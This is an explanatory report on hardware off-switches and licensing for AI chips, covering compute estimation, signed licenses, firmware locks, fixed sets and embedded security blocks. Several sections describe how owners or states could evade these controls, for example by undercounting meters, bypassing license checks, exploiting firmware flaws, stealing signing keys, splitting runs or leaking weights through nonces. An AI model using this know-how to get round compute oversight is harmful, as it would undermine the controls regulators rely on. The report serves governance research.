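# Hardware Off-Switches for AI Chips and Legal Powers to Monitor AI Training Runs

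## Background: chips, training runs and signed licenses

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs, such as the H100, which companies link by the thousand to train and run large language models. An off-switch stops a chip from working unless someone with the right key has authorized its use. Researchers have proposed building off-switches, usage limits and reporting functions into AI chips so that a regulator or a group of states could check how owners use them and stop that use if necessary. Legislators have written laws that would track chips after sale, require developers to report very large training runs, or allow a government to order a shutdown.

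Most of these ideas depend on measuring the computation that goes into a model, and many also need a chip that can distinguish a genuine permission from a forged one, neither of which takes much mathematics.

### Why regulators look at chips

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, which means the calculation a company performs or has the capacity to perform. Data and algorithms are information. Once a paper or data set is online, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The same is true of a finished model, which is a large file of numbers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Chips, however, are physical goods. While one company runs a chip at full load, nobody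 else can use it, and whoever has the chip in their building can shut out everyone else by disconnecting it.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of them in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. The sites have grown since. The largest one known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and draws about 1.1 gigawatts.

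Few firms can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. It depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of all AI compute, which includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, at over 60%. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

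The tightest bottleneck in AI chip production may come late in the process. In 2025 the four largest chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. A regulator counting AI chips at the source would probably learn more from the packaging lines than from the foundries' total output.

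AI chips can be counted, but public counts are imprecise. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, and most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. A rule that binds Nvidia also does not bind Huawei, which by Epoch AI's estimate shipped about 100,000 Ascend 910B chips in the first quarter of 2024, with the computing power of about 35,000 H100s. Nvidia shipped about 550,000 H100s and H200s in the same quarter. A more fundamental limit, which Sastry and colleagues concede, is that running one copy of a trained model takes far less compute than training it. Regulating chips therefore gives a regulator good control over training but little over small-scale use.

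### Training runs and how to measure them

A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model's weights from data. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside the model, which start out random. The training program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compares the model's guess at the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It does this for trillions of tokens. The unit of total computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point.

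There are two standard ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so four more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, tests the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more careful calculation, which allows for the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of around 6%. A more important adjustment is to count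 only the active parameters in the many models that use only some of their parameters on any given token.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

**compute = chips × speed × utilization × time**

Speed here means the chip's theoretical peak, which for an H100 is close to 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

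A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% utilization, performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The company xAI reached this number of chips, all H100s, at its Memphis site in July 2024. At that rate, the cluster takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in some American laws. It passes the European Union's threshold of 10^25 before the end of the third day.

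Utilization is the least certain term in this product. An inspector who knew only that 100,000 such chips had run for 29 days could estimate the total at between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. The running time also depends on the number format. Chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using 8-bit numbers would cut the 29 days to roughly 15 at the same utilization. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for its AI law count every operation equally, whatever the precision.

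Erben and colleagues report that the two methods give similar answers when both sets of facts are available, and differ by at most a factor of two even with some guesswork. Epoch AI, an outside observer, prefers to count from parameters and tokens where it can, because that avoids guessing at utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. Parameter and token counts are trade secrets, whereas a cloud company that rents out the chips already has a fair idea of how many were running and for how long. The hardware figures are also the only ones a chip could record by itself.

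Neither formula specifies which compute counts toward the total. The Commission's guidelines include compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even if some of the data is discarded, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. The guidelines exclude safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Under the guidelines, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. This margin is wide by accounting standards, but a much narrower one seems impractical because developers may have to produce the figure before the run has finished.

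Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10^26 operations. It extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run in its records is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would occupy the example cluster for almost five months.

### Keys, signatures and nonces

A regulator who wants to control a chip in someone else's building has to get a message to it, and the chip needs a way to reject fakes. The usual tool is public-key cryptography. A computer generates a matched pair of very large numbers, called the private key and the public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature for a message, which is a string of digits that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can check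 the fit, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody is known to have a practical way to work out the private key from the public key with present computers, though a large enough quantum computer could do it for the schemes in common use, including RSA, the algorithm that Washington failed to contain.

A license is a signed message that permits a chip to do a limited amount of work or run for a limited time. The authorizer holds the private key used to sign it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes roughly the following exchange. When the chip's remaining allowance is low, a circuit on it generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the authorizer. The authorizer writes a message that grants further operations and includes the number, signs it and sends it back. The chip checks the signature against the public key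 stored in its circuits and confirms that the number matches the one it generated. The allowance goes up only if both checks succeed. Otherwise, the chip halts when its existing allowance runs out.

The random number is a nonce, a number used once. Without it, the owner could save one genuine license and reuse it every morning for years. Real nonces are much longer than eight digits. Petrie calculates that a new 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones.

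The chip doesn't need to keep a secret for this exchange. A thief who cuts it open and reads every circuit finds only the public key, which can't be used to sign licenses. The thief can still try to damage or bypass the circuit that checks signatures, and most of the engineering in the proposals goes into preventing that.

The license check may also happen in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip and that the manufacturer can update after sale. The firmware can be signed as well as the license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how an H100 verifies the manufacturer's signature on its firmware when it starts up. This means an owner cannot simply load a version with the license check removed.

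Remote attestation uses the same mathematics in the opposite direction. The chip holds its own private key and signs a statement about its identity, software or activity, which a distant party can check. That party normally supplies a nonce for the chip to include, so that the owner cannot pass off an old statement as current. The H100 already has the basic parts, including keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture, and cloud companies use attestation to reassure customers who share their machines. It has two drawbacks as a tool for regulators. First, the party under scrutiny holds the device that contains the key, and anyone who extracts the key can sign any statement they like. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore propose sealing the chip in an enclosure that wipes the key if someone tampers with it. Second, every frontier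 training run is spread over many GPUs, and according to Ansari, the protected mode that attestation relies on did not yet cover such jobs as of April 2026.

### Why a remote off-switch has to be a dead-man's switch

A remote stop command can turn off a chip only if the chip's owner cooperates. An owner who does not want to stop can disconnect the chips from the internet, put them in a shielded room, or move them to a location unknown to the authorizer. Signing the command does not help, because the owner can still keep it from arriving, and the chip cannot distinguish a blocked command from one that was never sent.

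A dead-man's switch makes stopping the default. The name comes from the handle that a train driver has to keep pressed; if the driver collapses, the train brakes. A chip built on this principle stops when its permission runs out, so no stop signal has to reach it. If the owner blocks every message, the chip receives no renewal and shuts down. The owner cannot forge a renewal without the authorizer's private key.

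The drawback is that faults also turn chips off. If the connection fails, lawful users' chips stop along with everyone else's. Petrie proposes making licenses last for days and keeping other delivery routes open, such as satellite links or a courier carrying a storage device. If the authorizer permanently loses its keys, every chip that depends on them stops permanently, and if someone steals the keys, the thief can issue unlimited licenses. Keeping backup copies in several places protects against loss but gives a thief more places to try. Petrie suggests splitting the signing power among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

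A long license helps users with bad connections, but it also lets a stolen chip keep working until the license expires. A 30-day license would cover the whole 29-day run in the example above. Petrie and colleagues give three months as a possible interval for a related rule, under which a chip stops unless its owner installs a firmware update. That is long enough for three such runs in a row. They would make the interval adjustable, but a shorter one would presumably reach a chip only with its next update, which a hidden chip never gets.

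### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari separates monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people who write about these mechanisms often conflate. Monitoring means finding out what someone is using compute for. Verification means establishing that a particular claim about that use is true. Enforcement means preventing or penalizing breaches of the rules.

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26. The data center's electricity meter shows weeks of steady heavy load. Reading the meter is monitoring, but it is rather coarse because a climate simulation can look much the same. Comparing the declared figure with signed records from the chips would be verification. Withholding the next license would be enforcement, and so would suspending the developer's cloud account, a cruder step.

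An off-switch by itself does only the last of these jobs. It can stop a chip without revealing what the chip was computing. This protects privacy, but the authorizer has to learn from another source whether a renewal is deserved. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes the same point about export controls, which can be enforced only as far as someone can verify compliance. Verification tools are also the least developed. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari reviews, those already in use mostly monitor (cloud billing records, power meters) or enforce by administrative means (export controls, account suspensions). Physical inspection is the only form of verification he rates as ready now. Tamper-resistant counters on the chip, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches all still need research and development.

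Petrie leaves open who would hold the keys, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues allow for a wider range of parties that could set the rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states that would have to agree.

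## Firmware licensing: an off-switch for chips that already exist

New AI chips take years to design and even longer to replace the old ones. Firmware is quicker because a manufacturer can update it on chips it has already sold. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes one of the simplest off-switches that could be added this way, in which the chip counts its own use and stops when it runs out of signed licenses. Petrie estimated it could be in service within a year. The drawback is that the lock depends on a single check, which the owner could try to bypass because they have physical access to the chip.

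### Two proposals from January 2024

The idea grew out of export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, asked for technical ideas to support the rules.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would check that the firmware is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip has a current "operating license". If either check failed, the chip would not run. They argued that smuggling forces ordinary export controls to cover many countries, which costs American firms sales and alienates allies.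 With a license that needs renewing, officials could allow a sale and still stop the chip from running later by refusing to renew.

Aarne, Fist and Withers thought the hardened module would take leading chip firms between 18 months and four years. In the meantime, they suggested a firmware version for chips already due to go to countries with a high risk of smuggling. They proposed following this with chips that show visible signs of tampering, and eventually chips that resist it.

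Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, another think tank, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in the same month. They called their version "offline licensing", which Petrie and colleagues treat as much the same as an operating license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the RAND scheme into a license, a meter that tracks use, and a "throttling action" that takes effect when the license runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or running time. The throttling can be partial; in RAND's version, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

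Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock extra features on Intel chips, is a commercial precedent for firmware licensing. It shows that licensing works as a product, but it is weak evidence about security, because a customer has more to gain from breaking a regulator's lock, and possibly getting a supercomputer, than from avoiding Intel's fee.

### From license to shutdown

Kulp and Aarne's teams described the mechanism in outline. Petrie supplied a specific design. Each license is a small file with three entries: the ID of the chip it is for, a license number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is part of the firmware, and the manufacturer has signed the firmware, so an owner cannot substitute a different key. The chip then works as follows:

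1. On starting up, it verifies its firmware and looks in its memory for a license.
2. It accepts a license only if the chip ID is its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure (a negative one is not) and the signature is genuine.
3. It permanently records the license number, adds the cycles to its allowance and works normally. Each cycle reduces the allowance by one.
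4. At zero it halts and looks for another license. If there is none, it reports an error and does no computation until the owner supplies one.

The license number prevents reuse, as the nonce did in the exchange described earlier, but the chip does not have to send a request first. An owner can collect the IDs of all the chips in a building, email them to the regulator and load the replies by hand, so the scheme works in data centers with no internet connection. An owner can also load several licenses in advance so that work doesn't stop when one runs out.

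Issuing licenses in advance creates a loophole, because an owner who expects a crackdown can hoard them. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more, the regulator require a signed statement from each chip that it has used its old licenses. A smaller drawback for lawful users is that switching a chip off forfeits the rest of its current license.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time, which is easy to write rules about. The sample license in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a data-center GPU. The 29-day run on 100,000 chips from the earlier example would need five licenses per chip, or half a million in all. Software could handle most of the licensing. Petrie would have the regulator make the licensing decisions, since a manufacturer has commercial reasons not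 to turn a customer down, and the manufacturer's servers deliver the files.

A cycle count measures how long a chip ran but not what it did. It suits an export rule, which either allows a buyer to use the chip or doesn't. It suits a compute threshold less well, because the number of operations per cycle depends on the job.

### What the chip must already have

Petrie's design needs three hardware features. The first is firmware verification, often called secure boot, a signature check at start-up that keeps an owner from loading altered firmware.

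Signatures alone don't stop an owner from reinstalling last year's firmware, which is also validly signed but has no license check. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and it will not start with older firmware. But if a release that meets the minimum has a flaw, the owner of a chip last updated before the fix can keep exploiting that flaw indefinitely.

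The chip also needs secure non-volatile memory to hold its ID and the record of used licenses. This memory keeps its contents when the power is off, and the owner cannot rewrite it. Petrie prefers eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow once and never restore. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could copy its contents, use a license, and then write the copy back, erasing the record that the license was used.

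Fuses are scarce, however. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If it has 100 and each license uses one, weekly licenses would exhaust them in under two years. Making them last for a chip's five-year life would require licenses of about 18 days. With 30 spare bits, each license would have to last about two months, long enough to complete the 29-day run twice. A regulator who wanted short licenses might have to use Petrie's alternative, a nonce exchange, which needs no record of past licenses but requires a response from the regulator after every restart.

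The evidence that the H100 has all three features is decent but partly indirect. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the chip, which lists secure boot with code authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory, because it must store its minimum version number where the owner can't change it. Nvidia also burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100, which would give each chip an identity that is hard to fake. It is not known how much room is left for license records.

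Documents on newer firmware and chips support the same conclusion. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use confidential-computing features with firmware version 1.8.0 or later on H100-generation servers are "not supported" in rolling back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the hardware blocks rollback or only that Nvidia won't help with it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, also runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia probably kept rollback protection in the newer chips, but Blackwell's spare fuse space is as much a guess as the H100's.

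### A year, once a manufacturer agrees

Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and deployment within twelve months. Petrie compared a license check with the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some gaming cards in 2021, and thinks the license check is probably easier because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

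The estimate dates from April 2024. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development, and cited an earlier assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes. But Ansari rated licensing that builds on existing commercial security features as near-term, which is closer to Petrie's view. Petrie's estimate of a year covers engineering time, starting only when a manufacturer decides to do the work. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches in its chips.

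For chips already in use, someone has to install the update, usually the owner. New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware and the minimum version already set. For existing chips, Petrie suggests a legal duty to update. Failing that, owners who refuse could lose their warranty or their favorable treatment from BIS on future purchases. These measures would probably work on a large cloud company, but they would not work on a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and can leave the old firmware in place. The update therefore reaches the existing chips that regulators worry about least, and is more useful against thefts and diversions that happen after installation.

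Manufacturers would want something in return. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department promises access to certain foreign markets for chips with specified security features. In December 2024, CNAS returned to the idea, urging the department to define features that would exempt a chip from new restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues think governments would need extremely high confidence in the hardware before lifting existing controls, and that a likelier benefit is to stop the controls from spreading to more countries. However, Nvidia would gain most from access to China, where a firmware lock is least likely to hold.

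### One check in the owner's hands

A license check has to withstand the chip's own user, whereas most chip security protects the user from outsiders. The user can take the chip to a laboratory, cut its power at a chosen moment or open it up. Petrie's paper acknowledges that an attacker might defeat the check in any one of three ways: making the meter undercount, bypassing the comparison with the allowance, or disabling the part that halts the chip. Petrie's later design, which puts thousands of separate checks inside each chip, is meant to address this problem.

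An attack on the off-switch matters more if it can easily be repeated on many chips. Tampering with the circuits takes delicate work and expensive equipment, and it has to succeed separately on each of the tens of thousands of chips in a large training run. Petrie's case for the firmware version relies largely on this difficulty. But anyone who finds a flaw in a signed firmware release can use it on every chip with that release at almost no extra cost. A stolen signing key could also be used on many chips, whether it belongs to the regulator or the manufacturer. With the manufacturer's key, a thief could write new firmware that has no license check. Petrie therefore recommends outside auditors and rewards for people who report flaws, ideally at the manufacturer's expense.

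Petrie suggests unannounced inspections to detect physical attacks, with inspectors looking for damage and confirming that the chips are where they should be. The regulator would stop licensing any missing chips. Tamper-evident packaging, which can't be opened without leaving a mark, would make inspections more useful, but only for chips sold in the future. Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample. If 1% of the chips in a data center show signs of tampering, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

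A software break leaves no mark on a chip's packaging, but the regulator may be able to detect it from licensing records. A data center that draws full power after its owner has stopped requesting licenses would look suspicious. An owner at a known site would probably have to keep requesting licenses the chips no longer needed, and the regulator could still refuse them and send someone to check whether the machines had stopped. The chips' signed statements are less reliable in this situation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves open whether a determined owner could extract the private keys from current chips.

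These measures assume that the chips' owner wants to avoid getting caught. *Secure, Governable Chips* separates attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend heavily and don't care about discovery. Firmware licensing looks adequate for the first group, which includes most companies with a reputation and a supply contract to protect. Tamper evidence and inspections could make it partly effective against the second. Against a government that has seized a data center and barred the inspectors, it only delays unlicensed use until the attack on the chips succeeds.

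Even so, the fast version seems worth having if a manufacturer will build it. A later hardware version would use the same license files and approval process, so the legal and administrative work would carry over. The main danger is that officials will relax export rules because of a lock that has been tested only with cooperative users.

### Fixed sets: limiting which chips can work together

RAND's second mechanism, the "fixed set", restricts networking. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange their results constantly. Each chip would communicate at full speed only with a preauthorized group, called a pod, and very slowly with anything outside it. The chips would test for unauthorized changes, such as an extra chip in the pod, and disable themselves if they found any. The owner could still run finished models or train small ones.

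A pod of 128 H100s at 40% utilization would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations, so an owner who wanted to pass that threshold would have to link pods together. The difficulty depends on how fast the pods are allowed to exchange data. One proposal, which Ansari traces to the BIS request for ideas, would limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments at two bytes each is 810 gigabytes. Sending it would take more than 13 minutes if the whole pod shared a single 1-gigabyte-per-second link, but about six seconds if each chip had its own. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would block frontier training and still permit ordinary scientific computing.

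Progress in training methods is also weakening the case for this idea. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite DeepMind research in which training across separate sites used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth with comparable results. At that rate, the 13 minutes shrink to eight seconds. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker would not have to defeat every chip, because a few compromised devices could carry the averaged results between pods. Faulty chips are a more mundane difficulty, since large clusters replace them regularly and a fixed set has to admit the replacements and nothing else.

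One practical advantage of fixed sets is that they don't need new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version that uses special networking equipment, with cameras and inspections to confirm that nobody has rewired it. The inspectors would not need to see any code. But the limits might have to be strict enough to hamper permitted work, such as running models that handle images or video.

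### Licenses and fixed sets as a "Pause Button"

Al Ramiah and colleagues include the two mechanisms in their plan for a global "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting all training runs above a set size. Most of them are independent researchers, and one belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. In the long term they would prefer a tamper-proof supervisor attached to each chip, but that needs years of research, so they would start with firmware licensing and with fixed sets that rely on slow cables and physical separation. They expect either to take about a year, and they rate the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low and of fixed sets as medium.

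A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of operations and could renew it automatically in normal times. It would refuse renewal if a chip moved to a prohibited country or came under a new export rule, and it could refuse all renewals to impose a pause.

The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues requires more than Petrie's firmware design provides, because it sets budgets in operations, while Petrie's chips count clock cycles. A per-chip budget is also a poor measure of the size of a training run, because 100,000 chips can each stay within their allowance and together exceed a threshold set for the whole run. The authorizer could add up the licensed amounts, but the total would not show whether the chips had worked on one model or many.

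Fixed sets provide some of the missing information because they limit which chips can have worked together. Licensing partly makes up for the weakness of fixed sets, because an owner would have to license about 780 pods to link them into the 100,000-chip cluster, and an authorizer could notice that. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend fixed sets only alongside a mechanism that limits total compute. They concede that an owner could still split a large run into many small pieces that each obey the rules, and inspectors might not detect it.

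The off-switch would also be slow. Each chip would run until its license expired, which could take up to a week under Petrie's sample license, up to two months for a chip with 30 spare fuse bits, and longer if the owner had saved up licenses.

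## Embedded off-switches: thousands of license checks inside one chip

The firmware off-switch has a single license check, and the person trying to defeat it owns the chip. Petrie's later design, from September 2025, would put thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each new AI chip. Each block checks its own license and controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic. Without a valid license, the block disables that logic and the chip produces wrong results.

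### One license from start to finish

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and does nothing useful. Each block then generates a 128-bit nonce. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that flips between 0 and 1 with slightly irregular timing. The oscillator needs only about 70 transistors. Petrie suggests combining several such sources to protect against an attacker who biases one of them.

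A controller on the chip collects the nonces and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authorizer. If the authorizer approves, it signs one license for each nonce. The licenses come back by the same route, and the controller gives each block its license. Nvidia's chips already contain small general-purpose processors that could serve as the controller. The route doesn't have to be secure, because an altered license fails the signature check.

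The block then checks the signature and the nonce. The public key is in mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the wiring when it prints the circuit. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation it performs then subtracts one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another license arrives.

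That logic can be very simple. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. A block could also handle part of an addition. Designers can put the blocks on signal paths where a small added delay doesn't slow the chip. They can also place the switch's transistors right beside the license circuit, so that tampering with one risks wrecking the other.

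A block that performs one operation per tick, at 1.7 billion ticks a second, would use about 7 × 10^13 units in half a day, so its counter needs 47 bits. Each block counts only its own operations, so the busiest blocks run out first, and the owner has to renew before they do.

Starting from zero largely prevents owners from hoarding licenses, as they can with firmware-locked chips. A restarted block generates a new nonce, so saved licenses no longer work. An owner could still build up a large allowance on a running chip, but only by requesting it from the authorizer, who would notice. Theft also becomes less rewarding, because a thief has to unplug the chip to carry it away, which wipes out the remaining allowance. However, lawful owners need a full set of new licenses after every restart.

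### Why many copies help the defender

Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one hole that the defender overlooked. Petrie argues that chip locking can reverse this, because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the logic next to it, and a single block left working can spoil the computation.

Suppose an attacker has a method that defeats each block's license check with 99.9% probability, independently of the others. On a chip with 10,000 blocks, the chance of defeating every check is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

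The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That is $100,000 per chip, several times the price of an H100, but only $10 for each of a chip's 10,000 blocks, which buys little time on a machine that can edit circuits this small. The harder case, which Petrie calls the ambitious one, is a state that has the chips and doesn't care about secrecy. Such a state may also have helped make the chips, or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

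But an attacker may not need to defeat every block. Petrie variously describes the requirement as defeating "every single security block" and "the majority". Manufacturers routinely sell GPUs with a few faulty cores switched off, and an attacker could try something similar by running work only on the unlocked parts of the chip. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path through the chip.

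The assumption that the blocks fail independently is more doubtful. They are copies of one another, so a mistake in the logic of one appears in all of them. A stolen signing key or a broken signature algorithm would also open every block at once. Adding copies makes more work for an attacker who must defeat the blocks one at a time, but it doesn't protect against an attack on something they share, which is why Petrie also wants blocks of several different kinds.

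### Transistors, nonces and signatures per second

Nearly all of a block's circuitry checks signatures. Petrie uses ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and assumes it takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

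The arithmetic is correct, but the starting figure is optimistic. *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), the source of the figure, describes a processor of 8,958 gates for a 163-bit curve. Designers today would normally choose a curve of about 256 bits, which takes a larger circuit. Ansari also considers 40,000 transistors tight once a designer adds protection against glitches and against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use, though the protection against power analysis matters less here because the main version of the block contains no secret. Even if the true figure were double, the blocks would use 1% of the chip's transistors. Fitting thousands of them into a crowded layout may be a bigger problem, and Petrie acknowledges that this could complicate the physical design.

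Wenger and Hutter's processor would be fast enough for a block that needs a license twice a day. It takes 285,000 clock ticks to do the main step of the calculation, and checking a signature takes two such steps. At 100 kHz, the very low speed for which they report its power use, a check would take about six seconds.

Petrie's estimate of the chance that a new nonce repeats an old one contains an error. With 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses a day for five years, there would be 3.65 trillion licenses. The paper's figure is 36 trillion, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. Since there are 2^128 possible nonces, the chance of a match is about 1 in 10^26 with the corrected number and 1 in 10^25 with the printed one. Both are negligible. Even at the higher chance, an attacker who could try ten billion nonces every second would need tens of millions of years to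 expect one match, and would get a single license for a single block.

The number of blocks has a greater effect on how much data must leave the chip. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes long, so 10,000 of them make 160 kilobytes. Petrie gives about 10 kilobytes, which is closer to the 16 that 1,000 blocks would produce. Both amounts are tiny for a network, but Petrie notes that they could worry operators of data centers that deliberately have no outside connection, because random numbers look like encrypted data. If someone had corrupted the blocks to send out stolen information instead of random bits, 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each could leak 32 gigabytes a day. Leaking a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes per parameter, would then take 25 days. With 1,000 blocks per chip, it would take more than eight months.

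The same inputs determine how many licenses the authorizer has to sign. If each block needs two licenses a day, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each require two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the rate is about 230,000 a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Covering all of them would take about 470,000 signatures a second with 1,000 blocks per chip and 4.7 million with 10,000.

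None of these rates looks prohibitive, since one core of an ordinary server processor can produce tens of thousands of ECDSA signatures a second. But the private key would be harder to protect than one that signs a few documents a year and can stay in a vault, because it has to be in constant use on machines that receive messages from the public. An authorizer could reduce the number of signatures by signing one list of nonces per chip, though each block would then need extra logic to confirm that its own nonce was on the list.

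### Blocks that rely on different things

Petrie outlines three other kinds of block, each of which works without something the main version needs. A chip could contain all of them.

One kind of block uses no random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a source of them is random. It builds its nonce from a permanent ID and a count of the licenses it has used. The count is stored in antifuses, tiny components that block current until a high voltage permanently makes them conduct. Daily licenses for five years would use about 1,800 antifuses, so Petrie allows 2,000 per block. Putting these in all 10,000 blocks would take 20 million antifuses per chip, and Petrie guesses that current chips have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. Probably only some of the blocks would therefore be of this kind. The high voltage also comes from outside the block, so an attacker who cut it off might stop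 the count from advancing and reuse a license. However, the authorizer can predict these nonces, so an attacker can't hide stolen data in them.

Another kind avoids public-key cryptography, whose common forms a large quantum computer could break. The block and the authorizer share a secret 256-bit key and use it with AES, the most widely used encryption standard, to confirm that a license is genuine. Each block has its own key, so extracting one doesn't unlock the others. The authorizer has to store every key. For a billion blocks, the keys take up 32 gigabytes, which is small enough to store or copy easily. Petrie puts the area of a protected AES circuit at 20 square micrometers on an older manufacturing process. This must be a misprint, because only a few dozen logic gates would fit in that area, and a realistic circuit would need several thousand, roughly as many as the ECDSA version.

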